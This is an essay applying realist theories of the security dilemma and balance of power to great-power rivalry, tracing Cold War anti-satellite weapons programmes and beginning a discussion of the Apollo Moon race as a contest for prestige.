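# Realism and great-power competition in AI and space: the security dilemma and the balance of power

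## Anarchy, survival and the security dilemma

Realism is a family of theories about how states deal with one another. Realists start from the premise that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. They call this condition anarchy, but an anarchic system can still be orderly, with plenty of trade and treaties and decades without a war. Realists conclude that each state must look after its own survival, and that states will therefore compete for power relative to one another even when none of them wants to fight.

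In *War and International Politics*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2025) names China, Russia and the United States as today's great powers and writes that security competition among them is back "with a vengeance". They compete in space technology and artificial intelligence, among other fields. Realists would expect much of that competition whoever held office in Washington, Beijing or Moscow. But states also build weapons because they want territory or prestige, because contractors and armed services lobby for them, or because leaders misread a rival, and the build-up can look much the same from outside whatever the cause. It therefore matters exactly what realists claim and which of them claim it, because they agree on less than their shared label suggests.

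### From anarchy to competition

John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", set out the argument in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). The world had by then split between two powers with atomic bombs, but he thought the problem was far older than the bomb. Wherever groups live side by side without belonging to some higher unity, each has reason to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Even if none of them is an aggressor, each acquires power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst and, in Herz's words, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

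In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) gave the security dilemma its standard definition, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Within a country, a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but he added that the British tended to overlook how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the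 British fleet.

Mearsheimer uses five assumptions to explain why two such states cannot simply tell each other that they mean no harm. He laid them out in his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) and repeated them in an Athens lecture, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (2026). He assumes that there is no authority above states, that every state has some capacity to attack, and that no state can be certain of another's intentions. He also assumes that states are broadly rational and that they put survival first, since a state that does not survive can pursue no other goals, but he does not assume that they are hostile.

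The argument depends most on the assumption that states cannot be certain of one another's intentions. Mearsheimer, who once worked in American air force intelligence, recalled in the lecture that analysts could count Soviet missiles, aircraft and armoured divisions quite well, but could not agree on what Moscow meant to do with them. Even a correct reading would not have settled the matter, because intentions can change. As Jervis had already argued, leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves. A cautious state therefore looks at what a rival could do. According to Mearsheimer, this is why Deng Xiaoping's policy of growing rich while speaking softly could not reassure the United States for long. Washington would pay little attention to China's soft language and would watch its economy, because military power grows out of economic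 power.

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave modern realism its structural form, drew two consequences from anarchy. The first concerns relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with a rival. Suppose an agreement would make one state richer by 10 and its rival richer by 20. Both would gain, but the first state might sensibly refuse if the rival could turn its larger share into weapons. The second is the balance of power, which means both the distribution of capabilities among states and their tendency to act against a rival that grows too strong. A state can do this by building up its own strength, which Waltz called internal balancing, or by forming coalitions, which he called external balancing. He thought a balance could form without any state aiming for one, just as a market price forms without any seller aiming for it.

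### Two states deciding whether to arm

Jervis analyzed the problem using the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the version with states, each state ranks the outcomes the same way: the best is for both to disarm, the next best is to arm while the other is disarmed, the third is for both to arm, and the worst is to be disarmed while the other arms. Attaching illustrative numbers to that ranking shows how much trust restraint requires.

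| Payoff to this state | Other state holds back | Other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state arms | 3 | 2 |

If this state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, since it yields 4 when the other also holds back and nothing otherwise. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only when 4*p* exceeds *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore still arm, even if it would much prefer that neither did.

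That threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because *p* measures what the rival will do, not just what it wants. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that its rival wants only safety. A peaceful rival has its own worries, though, and might trust this government enough to hold back only three times in four. Multiplying the two gives a 60 per cent chance of restraint, which is below the threshold, so the government arms. The rival sees the new weapons, lowers its own estimate, and arms as well. Jervis noted that merely voicing doubt can be enough, because a hunter who doubts the others aloud makes them more likely to defect, which gives him more reason to defect too.

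The result is very sensitive to the payoff for the worst outcome, in which a state holds back while the other arms. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited in this way drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. If attack is easy, a state that holds back alone risks conquest, so suppose the 0 in the table becomes −4. Holding back then yields 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, and arming yields *p* + 2, so holding back is better only when *p* exceeds 6/7, about 86 per cent. If defence is easy and holding back alone still yields 1.5, the expected payoff for holding back is 2.5*p* + 1.5 and the threshold drops to 1/3. The two governments rank the outcomes in the same order in all three versions, which differ only in the payoff for holding back alone.

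Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was politically stable and protected by the Channel, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so by the time a threat was unmistakable it might have been too late to respond. Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which Britain rejected. Jervis argues that Austria's greater vulnerability explains much of this disagreement.

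Officials have reasoned in nearly this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. According to the memorandum, a railway would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built, and Russia a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum concluded in favour of building. Jervis pointed out that it left out the possibility that neither side would build, which is the square worth 4 in the table.

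So far both states have been security seekers, which want only to be safe. A greedy state also wants expansion, whether for wealth, territory or prestige, and might value arming alone at 5. Arming is then its better choice whatever the other side does, because 5 beats 4 if the other side doesn't arm and 2 beats 0 if it does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round trust can't produce cooperation. Jervis held that indefinite repetition can, since each player then has something to lose if the other stops cooperating. A government may struggle to tell which kind of rival it faces, because a greedy state and a frightened one may order the same weapons.

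Two rivals that keep arming in response to each other may enter an arms race, an abnormally fast and reciprocal military build-up. Two states that modernise their forces at the usual pace, or expand them quickly for unrelated reasons, are not in an arms race, however large their budgets.

### When the dilemma is severe

Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that neither new weapons nor changes in polarity (the number of great powers in the system) weaken realism's power to explain. Only the end of the international system as we know it would do so. This is compatible with Jervis's view that weapons change how dangerous anarchy is, and he singled out two conditions.

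The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether attacking or defending is cheaper and more effective with the technology of the day. Jervis split it into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. The spending question matters for arms races, and invented figures can illustrate the mechanism Jervis described. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival can answer that with $25 million, and each increase is smaller than the last. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses are $150 million and then $225 million, and they keep growing. The question of striking first matters for crises. If the first strike decides a war, even a state that would prefer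 peace has a reason to attack before its rival does.

His other condition is distinguishability, meaning whether others can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. Jervis illustrated it with nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles could retaliate against cities, but they could also destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each new one was a possible threat to the rival's deterrent. Submarine-based missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were no use for finding other submarines. A state that wanted to threaten its rival's submarines would have to build anti-submarine forces, and the rival could see whether it did. So two states that relied on submarines could each build as many missiles as they liked without the other having to respond. Jervis admitted complications, including that anti-submarine forces also protect shipping and that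 a state may want to study the technology simply to learn how vulnerable its own submarines are.

Put together, the two conditions give four possible situations, which Jervis called worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posture cannot be distinguished from defensive | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but security requirements may be compatible |
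| Offensive posture can be distinguished from defensive | No security dilemma, but aggression possible; warning given | Doubly stable |

No case fits the top left corner fully, but Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close. The top right, where weapons are ambiguous but attack is hard, matches most periods of history. In the bottom left, peaceful states can show that they are peaceful by what they build, although a strong enough advantage for the attacker may tempt even them to move first. Jervis argued that Europe was really in the bottom right in the first decade of the twentieth century, since trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, but its leaders failed to see this. They armed, recruited allies in advance and rushed to mobilise because they had watched Bismarck win short, decisive wars and expected more of the same, a belief that the war then disproved.

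The theory is harder to apply if states act on their beliefs about the balance between offence and defence. In that case, engineering facts alone will not predict their behaviour, and beliefs inferred from that behaviour cannot explain it. Brad Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, makes a similar complaint about orbit, where he thinks officials overrate the attacker's advantage.

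Jervis's table also leaves out what the rival is like. Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) adds this explicitly. His theory has three kinds of variable, which are material conditions, motives and information. Material conditions determine what a state can do militarily; as Townsend explains, Glaser multiplies a state's power, meaning its resources relative to its rival's, by the offence-defence balance. Motives are whether the state is a security seeker, greedy, or some mixture. Information is what the state knows about its adversary's motives and what it thinks the adversary knows about its own. A government that overlooks the second part and assumes its own peacefulness is obvious will read a rival's build-up as proof of greed, when the rival may simply be unconvinced that the government is peaceful.

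Glaser's variables can offset one another. In Townsend's summary, the dilemma is very severe when a state faces a probably greedy rival and offence has the advantage, and essentially absent when the rival is probably a security seeker and defence has the advantage. It is moderate when only one of these variables is unfavourable. Glaser also separated arms races that a state ought to run from those it ought to avoid. Arming against a greedy rival can make war less likely, and restraint towards one is what he calls dangerous cooperation, so an arms race does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. Townsend objects that the scheme fails in the situations governments usually face, where neither offence nor defence has a large advantage and the rival's motives are unclear. He recommends hedging in such cases, and thinks the right hedge depends on whether others can recognise defensive forces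 as defensive.

Much of the American argument about China is about its motives. A 2012 George Washington University feature on Glaser's work describes one camp that believed China wanted to dominate its region and so favoured competitive policies, and another that thought China was largely content and favoured restraint. The two camps could agree on how many ships and missiles China had and still recommend opposite policies. The feature likens their split to the earlier one over the Soviet Union.

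### How much power is enough

Offensive realists, whose leading figure is Mearsheimer, hold that uncertainty drives great powers to seek as much power as they can get. Defensive realists hold that states seek enough power to be safe, and that restraint is sometimes the safer course. Waltz and Jervis are usually placed in this second school, along with Glaser, who has called himself a "contingent realist".

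Several critics have observed that Mearsheimer's five assumptions add nothing to Waltz's, so it is puzzling that the two men reach such different conclusions. Part of the explanation is how a state handles uncertainty about its rival's motives. In Glaser's account, a state estimates those motives and acts on the estimate, which in the arming example means comparing *p* with a threshold. Mearsheimer argues that a state cannot know its rival's intentions and so tends to assume the worst. This amounts to setting *p* close to zero, which always makes arming the better choice, because its payoff of 2 exceeds 0, −4 and 1.5. The offence-defence balance then no longer affects the decision to arm. Much of the disagreement between the schools is about whether worst-case reasoning is prudent or wasteful.

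They also disagree about whether gaining more power continues to make a state safer. Mearsheimer thinks it does, up to regional hegemony, where one state dominates its part of the world. Oceans prevent any state from achieving global hegemony. He said in Athens that the United States has achieved regional hegemony in the Western Hemisphere, and that Americans do not lie awake worrying about an attack from their neighbours. He added that the Chinese would be "out of their mind" not to attempt the same in East Asia, and that a hegemon will try to stop any other from emerging. Defensive realists answer that a state that seeks too much power provokes other states to form the coalition it fears.

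The historical record gives more support to defensive realists here. Jonathan Kirshner, himself a realist, has objected that regional hegemony can be worth having without being worth a bid for it. Of the five bids that Mearsheimer examined, those of Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan ended in ruin. Only the American bid succeeded, against unusually weak neighbours. A strategy that has destroyed most of the states that tried it is a strange choice for a rational state whose first goal is survival. A case in Mearsheimer's own lecture also supports his opponents. Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1870, after which Bismarck stopped expanding and concentrated on alliances.

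Critics also object that Mearsheimer treats uncertain intentions as unknowable. Canadians cannot be certain that the United States will never invade, yet they do not arm as if it might, despite the enormous gap in power. Mearsheimer also expects rational states to consider what other states want, which they could hardly do if they had no way to find out. And his account of the war in Ukraine depends on a confident reading of how Moscow saw NATO expansion.

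Still, offensive realists can reasonably reply that reassurance tends to be riskiest where states need it most. Townsend reproduces Evan Montgomery's analysis of when a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful. If offence has the advantage, even a small cut in forces is convincing, but it leaves the state exposed. If defence has the advantage, only large cuts are convincing. A state can show its motives without added risk only when offence and defence are roughly balanced and others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. These conditions are restrictive, though states can try to make them easier to meet through the weapons they choose.

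The assumption that states want to survive is also hard to apply, though few dispute it. A great power with nuclear weapons seldom has to choose between survival and extinction. It chooses between somewhat more safety and somewhat more of something else, such as lower taxes, and the rule that survival comes first offers little guidance on that choice.

Mearsheimer's most recent statement, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), surveys great-power competition over 226 years. According to a summary by India's World, it finds that there were nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, but none between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, despite their intense competition. Mearsheimer writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", and he expects the same three great powers to keep competing for another fifty years. His 2024 draft of the 2025 article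 had already said that great powers are always in security competition but obviously not always at war. His theory therefore firmly predicts that rivalry will exist, but is much weaker at predicting where it will be fierce. He distinguishes historical periods by the number of great powers, which at any one moment is the same for satellites as for computer chips, so a realist has to borrow from Jervis and Glaser to explain why competition is sharper over one technology than another.

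In *Correspondence*, a reply to the 2025 article, Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) argue that the disputes between schools of international relations ended long ago and that much of the article feels dated. They say realists can hardly claim to be the only people who take power seriously when European governments are rearming and experts of all persuasions weigh the military balance in Asia. This is a fair point about the profession, but it leaves open whether fear, greed or misjudgement explains a given build-up.

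### The state as a single actor

The discussion so far has treated China and the United States as single decision-makers, each with one set of goals. Realists call this the unitary-actor assumption. *A Calculus of Power*, Peter Gowan's review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, describes the states in realist theories as "so many black boxes or billiard balls", whose domestic arrangements the analyst may ignore.

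Waltz knew that governments contain factions, but he left them out of his theory and defended the choice with a comparison to economics. An economist can explain why prices fall in a crowded market without a theory of how each firm is run, because competition punishes any firm that ignores it. Waltz thought anarchy affected states in a similar way, and he kept his theory of the system separate from any theory of why a particular government made a given choice. He wanted to explain why states with very different constitutions and ideologies so often behave alike. Including domestic politics would have made individual decisions easier to explain but obscured that broad pattern.

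Mearsheimer is blunter about this limitation. He told the Athens audience that his theory leaves domestic politics "on the cutting room floor", and that this omission sometimes causes problems. His example was the book he wrote with Stephen Walt, another realist, about the Israel lobby. It argues that domestic pressure leads the United States to act against its strategic interest, and he readily agreed that this contradicts his theory. He thinks such cases are few, but others think they are common, particularly where companies and government agencies have large stakes of their own. Neoclassical realists take a middle position. They think international pressure comes first, but that its effect on policy depends on leaders, institutions and domestic politics.

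### Five predictions

Five predictions follow from the realist argument about how the United States, China and Russia will behave over space and AI. The two schools are not equally confident in them.

1. *Build-ups follow the rival's.* A new programme in one country should come after a programme in another and answer it, in size and in kind. Offensive and defensive realists both accept this. They differ over what happens when the rival slows down: a defensive realist expects a security seeker to ease off too, while an offensive realist expects it to press its advantage. A programme that started before the rival's, or that would have gone ahead without it, is evidence against both.

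2. *States care about relative position.* They should turn down profitable trade or useful joint projects when the rival stands to gain more. Offensive realists accept this with hardly any qualification. Defensive realists accept it where the rival could turn its gain into a threat, and expect the worry to fade where defence is strong.

3. *Rivalry is sharper where offence is favoured or where weapons are indistinguishable.* This one belongs to the defensive realists. Mearsheimer could grant that such conditions make a crisis more dangerous, but he would expect hard competition without them. If two technologies differ greatly in these respects and the rivalry over them is equally intense, that counts in his favour.

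4. *States balance against the strongest or most threatening power.* Both schools expect balancing, whether internal or external. Waltz had the strongest power in mind; Walt argued that states balance against the most threatening one, which need not be the same. The choice matters today. By Mearsheimer's reckoning the United States is the strongest of the three, China a close second and Russia the weakest, and he expects Washington and Moscow to have good reason to join forces against a rising China. Moscow has sided with Beijing instead, which, according to India's World, he regards as an important anomaly. Walt's version copes with it more easily, provided there is evidence of Russian fears other than the alignment itself.

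5. *Policy stays steady when leaders and domestic interests change.* Waltz and Mearsheimer are both committed to this as a broad tendency, although Waltz never claimed to predict single decisions. Glaser is less committed, because in his theory a new government with different motives may rationally choose a different strategy. An abrupt reversal after an election would be evidence against the prediction, unless the rival's capabilities had shifted at about the same time.

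## Anti-satellite weapons in the Cold War

The Cold War rivalry over satellites does not easily fit these predictions. An anti-satellite weapon is any means of destroying, disabling or interfering with a satellite, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had some from the 1960s. Neither built a large force of them, even though the two states were hostile and their satellites were fragile and flew on predictable paths. In a book review, the Secure World Foundation (2008), which promotes the sustainable use of space, contrasted the tens of thousands of nuclear weapons the rivals built with their much smaller number of anti-satellite tests.

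### From nuclear warheads to the F-15

The American and Soviet anti-satellite programmes both go back to 1959. That year an American bomber launched a missile that passed within 20 miles of an American satellite, according to *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the Soviet designer Vladimir Chelomei also conceived a manoeuvring "satellite destroyer" in 1959. Nikita Khrushchev disliked the prospect of American spy satellites over Soviet territory, while Washington worried about Soviet bombs in orbit. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1964 that the United States had begun work in 1962 and 1963 on systems that could destroy bomb-carrying satellites.

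On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The Soviet Union had recently broken a three-year pause in nuclear testing, and President Kennedy's more hawkish advisers wanted a show of strength. The explosion released about 10²⁹ energetic electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in an artificial radiation belt. Seven satellites failed within months, mostly because the radiation ruined their solar cells, according to *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* by the NASA scientist Stassinopoulos (2015). The communications satellite Telstar, launched a day after the test, received an estimated 100 times the expected radiation dose. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed at least six affected satellites, including four American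 ones, the British Ariel I and the Soviet Kosmos 5.

The United States armed its anti-satellite interceptors with nuclear warheads because guidance was poor at the time and a large nuclear warhead could destroy a satellite without coming close to it. The Army operated Nike-Zeus missiles on Kwajalein Atoll in 1963 and 1964. The Air Force then kept Thor missiles on Johnston Island until 1970 and formally retired the system in 1975.

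Soviet designers had also planned a nuclear warhead at first. They gave it up after studying nuclear explosions in space and finding that the effects would disable Soviet satellites along with American ones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space*. Their interceptor carried conventional explosives instead. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012), the 1,400-kilogram craft waited on the ground until the target's orbit passed over the launch site, which took six hours on average. It then entered the same orbit, closed in over one or two circuits of the Earth, and exploded within tens of metres of the target, spraying it with shrapnel.

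The first series of Soviet trials ran from 1963 to December 1971 and included about seven interceptions. The weapon detonated in five of them. After a pause, the Soviet Union ran four tests a year in 1976 and 1977, then about one a year until 1982, for a total of around twenty interceptions in two decades. Sources disagree about when the weapon became operational, giving dates from 1971 to the late 1970s.

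During the same two decades, the two governments also agreed on some rules. In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that states treat spying by satellite as incompatible with humanity's aims in space. By 1967 it had come to see arms control in space as useful, and the United States wanted other states to accept its reconnaissance satellites as legitimate. The Outer Space Treaty of that year bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It does not explicitly prohibit attacks on satellites, and it allows states to test anti-satellite weapons. Within months the Soviet Union tested and deployed a nuclear weapon designed to enter orbit and brake before completing a circuit. Johnson's administration accepted the argument that a partial orbit did not violate the treaty.

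The more important rule for satellites came in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant reconnaissance satellites. A 1971 agreement already required each side to notify the other at once of any sign of interference with missile-warning systems. According to Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, every major arms control agreement since the 1972 treaty has repeated the non-interference rule, up to New START in 2010.

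The Soviet tests of 1976 and 1977 alarmed Washington. Stansfield Turner, then head of the CIA, said in 1978 that the "Russians can kill us in space" (quoted in Bateman 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*). In March 1977, President Carter had proposed that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites, and at the same time the Pentagon had announced that it was speeding up its military space programmes. Negotiators met in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement, and the talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

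The new American weapon was a small homing vehicle on a two-stage missile, which an F-15 fighter launched at high altitude. It destroyed its target by colliding with it at high speed. The aircraft could fly to a suitable launch point instead of waiting for the target to pass over a fixed site. The Air Force fired the weapon twice at empty points in space in 1984. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had declared a moratorium on Soviet anti-satellite tests, and Congress responded by attaching conditions to American ones. For fiscal 1985 it allowed no more than three tests against objects in space, and only after President Reagan certified that he was seeking an agreement in good faith.

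Reagan gave the certification in August 1985, and the Air Force then destroyed an ageing American satellite, Solwind, at an altitude of 555 kilometres. That December, one day after the Air Force launched two more targets, Congress banned further tests of the weapon against satellites. It renewed the ban in 1986 and again in 1987, this time with an exception if Soviet tests resumed. The Air Force gave up the programme. In 1988 Congress let the ban lapse but refused a $100 million request for a ground-based successor.

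### What reconnaissance satellites changed

Before satellites, the United States photographed Soviet bases from aircraft, and the Soviet Union shot some of the aircraft down. Satellites could photograph the bases regularly and without entering anyone's airspace. By the 1970s each government could count the other's missile silos and bombers well enough to sign agreements limiting them.

In the arming example from the previous section, restraint required a lot of trust because a state that held back while its rival armed fared very badly. Surprise adds to the harm, since the rival may have a long lead before anyone notices. A state that can see construction begin can respond early and lose much less. Satellites therefore have the same effect as easy defence did in that example. They lower the confidence a state needs before it can hold back, even though neither state has become friendlier.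 Satellites also protect against the opposite error, in which a government that cannot see its rival's forces assumes the worst and arms against weapons that don't exist.

A good count of a rival's missiles is enough to verify a treaty, but it is less reassuring than knowing what the rival wants. Mearsheimer's point that analysts could count Soviet missiles but could not agree on Moscow's intentions remained true after 1972.

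The Soviet Union used radar and electronic intelligence satellites to track ships, and the Reagan administration feared that they would guide attacks on the American fleet. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they posed only a limited threat at the time, because one or two satellites left gaps in coverage through which a ship might escape. The F-15 anti-satellite weapon was meant for low-orbiting satellites like these. From its planned bases, it could not have reached the higher satellites that warned Moscow of a missile attack. The agency noted that the United States presumably wanted the Soviet Union to keep some of its satellites, because a rival that could see it was not under attack was less dangerous.

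### Why neither side built more

Defensive realists can explain the restraint through nuclear deterrence. Each superpower relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and satellites helped both sides confirm that no attack was under way. Disabling the other side's satellites might have looked like the start of a nuclear war. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, from the University of Maryland, adds that the superpowers read the Outer Space Treaty as protecting satellites used for early warning, crisis communication and verification, but not satellites used for aggression. The agreements of 1971 and 1972 fit this reading, because they covered just those protected functions.

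Deterrence may explain why neither side attacked a satellite, but it explains less well why both still wanted the ability to do so. Four years after promising not to interfere with verification satellites, the Soviet Union resumed testing an interceptor that could threaten satellites in low orbits, where many reconnaissance satellites flew.

The political scientist James Clay Moltz offers a different explanation in *The Politics of Space Security* (2008). He argues that the two governments gradually learned about "collective bads", harms that fall on every user of space whoever causes them, such as radiation from nuclear tests and debris from destroyed satellites. A state that understood this would show restraint out of self-interest, even towards an enemy. Moltz thinks that poor communication between leaders, or an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage, could have produced a much more heavily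 armed rivalry.

His best evidence is the radiation from Starfish Prime, which damaged American, British and Soviet satellites alike. In 1963 the superpowers signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in space. The Soviet choice of a conventional warhead for its interceptor is also consistent with his argument. But the United States put its nuclear interceptors into service after Starfish Prime, so it learned at most not to test or use them lightly.

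There is less evidence that concern about debris restrained either side. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts nearly 900 fragments larger than 10 centimetres from the Soviet tests, which continued until 1982. The Solwind test alone produced more than 250 pieces that the radars of the day could track and another 800 to 900 smaller ones. The last tracked piece stayed in orbit until 2002. Such tests would be unlikely if concern about debris had been restraining either side. The Office of Technology Assessment also gave reasons other than debris for the limits that Congress set before the Solwind test. Members worried partly that a proven American weapon would end the Soviet moratorium. They also feared that it would make a later ban hard to negotiate, because the missile was small enough to hide and Moscow would suspect that the United States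 had kept some.

The weapons' limitations may be enough to explain much of the restraint before the late 1970s. Townsend credits the earlier calm in space partly to technical limits and to how little satellites then mattered, both militarily and economically. The Soviet interceptor had two known launch pads and could not reach the American warning and communications satellites in high orbits. Nuclear interceptors would have disabled their owner's satellites too. Czajkowski (2021), arguing from a realist position in *Anti-Satellite Weapons*, notes that both superpowers considered orbital bombardment and developed missile defences, yet never deployed either on a scale that mattered, because the cost and the added instability outweighed the gain. He thinks the same calculation applies to anti-satellite weapons.

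The timing supports this explanation, since American interest revived as satellites moved from taking photographs towards guiding forces in battle, which made them more valuable targets. However, technical limits cannot account for what happened after 1985. The F-15 weapon worked and was more flexible than its Soviet counterpart, and the Air Force wanted to continue, but Congress stopped the program.

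Domestic politics therefore best explains the end of the American programme, but it explains much less about Soviet policy. No legislature forced Andropov to announce his moratorium. The Office of Technology Assessment reported two interpretations of his motives, that he wanted a propaganda victory or that he hoped to limit a technology in which the United States would pull ahead. The second is consistent with realism. Even in Washington, the domestic debate was partly about strategy, since opponents of testing were trying to predict how the Soviet Union would respond.

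The two governments' restraint in these years was also only partial. In 1986, while the ban on F-15 tests against satellites was in force, Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, carried out an orbital interception. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts it as the only American test of that type. In 1987 the Soviet Union, still observing its moratorium, tried to launch what was reportedly an unarmed test platform for a "battle station" to counter American missile defences in space, but it fell into the Pacific. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had learned of the project only shortly before the launch, refused to fund it further.

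### How the predictions fare

The evidence moderately supports the prediction that states build up weapons in response to a rival's build-up. Most of the major steps responded to something the other side had done or seemed about to do, but seldom with a matching weapon. The Soviet Union developed its interceptor in response to spy satellites, and the United States developed its nuclear interceptors because it feared orbital bombs. American officials saw no need to respond to the Soviet tests of 1968 to 1971, although they suspected what the tests were for. Only the test series that began in 1976 led to a matching weapon. When the Soviet Union paused in 1983, the Reagan administration pressed ahead, as offensive realists expect, while Congress favoured restraint, as defensive realists expect. This split is hard to explain with a theory that treats the state as a single actor.

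Relative position mattered a lot in the failed talks. In 1978 the Soviet Union had a working interceptor, and the United States had a potentially better one that it had not yet tested. A permanent ban on testing might have locked in the Soviet lead, while a short one would have given American engineers time to catch up on the ground. The 1972 rule against interfering with satellites is harder to explain by relative position. The United States depended more on satellites for intelligence, because Soviet agents could learn a great deal from an open society, so it probably gained more from the rule. Moscow still accepted it, but as part of a treaty that also limited American missile defences, and it may have thought the whole bargain even.

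Anti-satellite weapons fit less well with the defensive realist prediction that rivalry is sharpest where attack is easy or weapons are ambiguous. Satellites looked easy to attack, and the weapons were very hard to distinguish from other systems. The Soviet Union objected that the American space shuttle could pull a satellite into its cargo bay, and any missile interceptor that reached space might hit a satellite. These conditions resemble the "doubly dangerous" case in Jervis's table, yet the competition stayed small. A defensive realist could reply that the relevant balance is between whole states, not between a satellite and its attacker. Destroying a few satellites would not have disarmed a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, so a first strike in orbit would have gained very little. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the technology of one domain is not enough to predict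 how intense a rivalry will be.

The case provides little evidence about balancing because there were only two great powers in space, and each could do little except build up its own forces. Both did so modestly. China began research on collision weapons in the 1980s, apparently prompted by the Soviet and American work, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The prediction that policy stays steady under new leaders fits Soviet policy better than American policy. The Soviet moratorium continued under Andropov's successors, Konstantin Chernenko and then Gorbachev. In the United States, Carter offered a mutual ban, Reagan at first refused to negotiate, and Congress then prohibited tests against the administration's wishes. Relations had soured before Reagan took office, so domestic politics does not explain all of that change. But when Congress stopped the American tests in December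 1985, the Soviet Union had not tested its interceptor for three years, and no new Soviet capability explains the decision.

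## The Moon race and today's rival lunar coalitions

In the years when the superpowers built few anti-satellite weapons, they spent heavily on reaching the Moon, where neither had anything to defend. The Apollo programme, which landed American astronauts there between 1969 and 1972, cost more than 4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak. A state might go to the Moon for security, if something there would add to its military strength; for position, to occupy a useful site before a rival does; or for prestige, to win the admiration of others. Security and position fit easily into realist theory, but the evidence on Apollo points mostly to prestige.

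### Apollo as a contest for prestige

In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart (2022) argues that scholars have wrongly treated the space race as an extension of the arms race. In her definition, a state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone else thinks it has some admired quality. A secret weapon can therefore make a state safer without adding to its prestige. A state competing for prestige should choose projects that are dramatic, hard to copy and easy for laypeople to understand, whether or not they have any military use.

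The reaction to Sputnik, the first satellite, fits this description well. In August 1957, 38 days before the launch, the Soviet Union announced a missile that could reach any part of the globe. The missile directly threatened American cities, but the international press took little notice. Sputnik caused an uproar, although it was a 184-pound ball with a simple radio transmitter and American officials concluded that it revealed nothing new about Soviet missiles. President Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He may have seen an advantage in it, since a Soviet satellite passing over other countries set a precedent for the reconnaissance satellites that the CIA was secretly developing.

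Eisenhower still asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes, and admitted that two-thirds of it was mainly to steady public opinion. He also put the Saturn rocket on a crash schedule because he thought only a big booster would have a major psychological effect. Saturn was no use as a missile, and smaller rockets could launch military satellites.

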